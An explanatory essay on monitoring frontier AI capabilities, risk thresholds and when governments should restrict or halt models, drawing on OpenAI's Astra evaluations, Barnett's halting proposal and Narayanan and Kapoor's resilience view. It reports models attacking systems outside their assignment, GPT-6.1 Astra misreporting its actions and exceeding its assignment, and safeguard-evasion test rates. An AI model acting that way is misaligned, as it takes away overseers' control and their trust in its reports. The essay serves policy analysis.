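In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for the largest developers' models. The R Street Institute cites his objection that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" regardless of how risky they were. A year later he signed SB 53, which only required companies to disclose information. The November recommendations again include audits and emergency shutdowns, so Newsom's objection applies to them much more than to SB 53.

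## What a measurement should lead to

Suppose a test shows that a new AI model can break into well-defended computer networks. A government could warn hospitals to repair their systems, or it could stop the company from selling the model. People who accept the same test result often disagree about which it should do.

### Warnings for defenders

Narayanan and Kapoor would start with the hospitals, because they want policy to build *resilience*, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the main defences against misuse belong at the points an attacker must get past after using a model. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks an employee into giving away a password. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but email filters, browser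 warnings and staff training can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent is screening orders for synthetic DNA.

On this view, a capability test is useful because defenders can learn from it what to strengthen and how soon. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather measure the balance between attackers and defenders than attackers' abilities alone, since the same skill can help both. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, they point out that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, yet they became a standard part of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

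They admit that earlier transitions were painful. After the internet let malicious software spread by itself, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience, which requires many agencies and local bodies to work together. This is the weakest part of their proposal, because a warning won't help a school that has nobody to act on it.

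### When should a government restrict a model?

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the May essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praises their idea of AI as a normal technology but asks what would follow if it were wrong. He writes that cars changed the world but didn't turn themselves into fighter jets. According to the Knight Institute essay, he thinks AI is unlike earlier technologies because it can gain dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't expect. He concludes that this "compels" the government to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

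Kapoor and Narayanan call such a measure *extraordinary* and give three criteria for recognising one:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect rather than harm that anyone has demonstrated.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer whose customer commits a crime.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

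A measure can be extraordinary without meeting all three criteria, but the more it meets, the stronger the justification it needs. The order in June to withdraw Claude Fable 5 seems to meet all three. It came days after the launch, it fell on the developer, and no published procedure set out what Anthropic had to show. By contrast, Kapoor and Narayanan rank voluntary testing before release as fairly mild, and think it could give defenders more time.

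They mainly criticise *nonproliferation*, which means policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Nuclear nonproliferation is partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck, because the core techniques are well known and a rival state can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would therefore have to keep adding restrictions, first on open-weight models and then perhaps on customers' access to closed ones. If someone leaked a model or found a much cheaper way to train one, the protection could fail at once, and a country that had relied on it would have few other defences.

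This is a good argument against relying on restrictions for years, but a weaker one against a short delay. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and three months could matter a lot if hospitals used them to repair their systems. Their argument assumes that society will survive the first failures and learn from them. The AI Futures Project, which doesn't assume this, objects to classing a risk as speculative and then giving it low priority. It also rejects waiting until risks are close to prepare for them.

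### Tracking AI in order to stop it

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to track AI so that they can halt its development if they ever need to. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett argues that it is much easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to control a finished one. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but the finished model can run on a few. One of the largest open models takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted.

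Governments would therefore need to know about dangerous capabilities before a company trained a model that had them. Barnett recommends mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, as well as protection for whistleblowers. Governments could go further and station inspectors permanently at AI companies, as the US does at nuclear power plants.

Much of this resembles what Narayanan and Kapoor want. But Barnett also wants new chips that work only if they report their location, and wants to keep chip manufacturing concentrated. He says comprehensive monitoring of training may be of little direct use to a government that relies on lawsuits or companies' own reports.

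Barnett doesn't think anyone can yet recognise the point at which a halt would come too late. Benchmarks often miss important abilities, so governments that track capabilities might learn of that point only after passing it. Barnett concludes that they should prepare early instead of waiting for clearer evidence. That is reasonable for cheap preparations, such as keeping records of chip sales, but less persuasive for expensive ones unless the government already thinks catastrophe fairly likely.

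### How a threshold works

A *threshold* is a level of measured capability or risk at which someone must take a stated action. Setting one means choosing an indicator, a level, an action and a person responsible. For example, the manager of a riverside campsite might be responsible for evacuating it when the height of the water at a bridge reaches four metres. Without an agreed level, the campsite may flood while the manager and the owners are still arguing about whether to evacuate.

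OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model at High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical must also have them during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides.

For cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. The words "many" and "well-protected" leave room for judgement, which makes the threshold harder to pass by training for a particular test but easier for OpenAI to interpret in its own favour. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework, and was doing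 so in August just as its models were reaching the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

On 30 November OpenAI proposed thresholds for the whole industry. The table compares them with its own cyber threshold.

| Part of the threshold | OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | OpenAI's industry proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Benchmarks and expert-led tests | Perplexity, together with other evaluations |
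| Level | Described in words | Not stated |
| Action | Adequate safeguards during development and before release | Show that safeguards are sufficient before going further |
| Person responsible | OpenAI's leadership | Not stated |

*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". For the first threshold, the company would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because more capable models have been harder to monitor.

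Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. A company could therefore stay below a perplexity threshold while its model became much better at finding security flaws. The other evaluations would have to detect this, but OpenAI hasn't said which ones it means.

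### Test results that changed a decision

OpenAI acted before it was sure that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, said that the company could not rule out that level. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. This is a sensible way to use weak evidence, because the company could reverse a short pause if Astra turned out to be below the threshold.

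By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data. The company then built a test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws to solve part of it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which Astra also found a way to take over a computer when the browser opened a file.

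The rating delayed Astra's release but didn't prevent it. OpenAI released the model widely from 3 September, at first limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In tests that tried to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve got past the model itself, though OpenAI has other filters.

The choice of test can determine the result. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, a pre-release version of Astra attacked targets outside its assignment. Both results may be right, since the tests differed. Astra would therefore have passed a rule based on OpenAI's test but might have failed one based on the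 institute's.

GPT-6.1 Astra failed on behaviour rather than capability. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it was less accurate than its predecessor in telling users what it had done and tended to go beyond its assignment without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Customers want that persistence, but it can lead an agent to ignore limits. OpenAI gave up an October launch because of these findings, but without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the next model met the same standard.

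Anthropic weakened a similar commitment in February 2026. It had promised in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In the new version, it dropped that promise for cases where it doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. But a test can then show that a model is unsafe without leading to a pause, because the decision also depends on how close the competitors are.

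OpenAI has the same problem. It says its September pause put it at a real disadvantage against competitors, and that it doesn't know whether other companies follow comparable standards. Common thresholds could help, but only if someone could check that every company kept to them.

### How much time does a warning give?

Suppose the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, roughly the recent rate. If a yearly report takes a month to prepare, its data are one month old at publication and 13 months old just before the next report. By then, the length of the tasks the best models can complete has grown by a factor of 2^(13/4), or about 9.5.

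Defenders also need to know how soon criminals will have a model that nobody can supervise. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available models at a few months at most. The table shows what happens if a closed model gains a dangerous ability just after data collection for a report ends. Each report takes a month to prepare.

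| How often reports appear | Wait until a report covers the ability | Improvement in the best models by then | When the warning arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 13 months | 9.5 times | 6 to 9 months after open-weight models have the ability |
| Every six months | 7 months | 3.4 times | 0 to 3 months after |
| Every three months | 4 months | 2 times | 0 to 3 months before |
| Every month | 2 months | 1.4 times | 2 to 5 months before |

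A yearly report may still be good enough for tracking employment, which changes more slowly. A yearly report on cyberattacks could describe a danger hospitals had already faced for six months. A monitor with access to unreleased models could give more notice. But some criminals will get around the safeguards on closed models, so defenders can't count on having the whole delay to prepare.

Even a monthly report leaves little time for slow repairs, so the alarm should be set below the dangerous level. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to prepare for open-weight models that can do cyber tasks that take an expert 40 hours. If those models trail the best closed model by five months and test results take a month to reach the hospitals, the alarm has to sound eight months before the best closed model reaches 40 hours. Task length doubles twice in eight months, so the alarm should sound at 10 hours.

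The forecast could be wrong in either direction. At the slower rate METR measured up to early 2025, a doubling every 207 days, the hospitals would be ready almost six months early. At METR's faster estimate of 89 days, they would be about two months late. Officials would therefore need to revise the alarm level as the trend changed.

### Is monitoring a first step to control?

People who dislike regulation may suspect that governments will use monitoring to take control of AI. Barnett gives them some reason to, because he says slowing or steering AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. A government that already knew where every large cluster of chips was could shut them down more easily.

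Some government responses to new technologies have lasted, while others have been reversed. The Knight Institute essay notes that terrorism after the invention of dynamite led to a lasting growth in FBI surveillance. The US government also tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. But court rulings and executive branch decisions later undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online commerce.

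California officials recommended emergency shutdown powers after the Hugging Face attack, which the victim made public, not after a report under the state's disclosure law. The recommendations can look like a result of monitoring because they came fourteen months after the law passed. But a frightening incident can lead to demands for control with or without monitoring.

The risk also depends on what governments collect. Incident reports and surveys of AI use give officials little direct power over a company, while chips that stop working unless they report their location give them a lot. Someone who wants monitoring without control can support the reports and surveys while opposing such chips.

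Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop. Supporters of monitoring should answer the same question, and thresholds would help them. If a law requires a warning to hospitals when a model gets a certain test result, officials would need new authority to ban the model over that result. Legislators could grant that authority later, but they would have to do it openly.

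### Can monitoring replace action?

The opposite worry is that companies will measure a danger and then carry on anyway. Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that this happened before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had warnings, but each team saw a different problem. A researcher might see odd behaviour in a model, a security system might flag suspicious use of a password, and an engineer might find that a service had stopped working. Nobody combined these findings to work out what the agents could do with everything they had shared.

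Singh compares this to the decisions that led to the Challenger disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that each time people at NASA judged a technical fault acceptable, that judgement became a reason to accept the next one. Singh thinks OpenAI should learn from this by requiring its safety team to review every team's findings before tests restart. The safety team should be able to refuse a restart, and the company should record its reasons so others can examine them later.

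More monitoring might also have helped. OpenAI says its current system for reading agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But staff had misread earlier alarms, so they might have misread that one too.

Anthropic's February policy is a better example of reporting that continues after a commitment to act has ended. The company still promises to publish reports on its models' risks, but readers may learn of a danger that the company has no stated duty to stop.

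OpenAI has moved some way towards what Singh wants. It kept one large training run on hold until 28 August, when the run met new safety and security requirements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that every model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release, but only that the company's safety advisory group "may" review these decisions. Singh's proposal would let a safety team block a restart, whereas OpenAI's framework leaves the final decision to the company's leadership.
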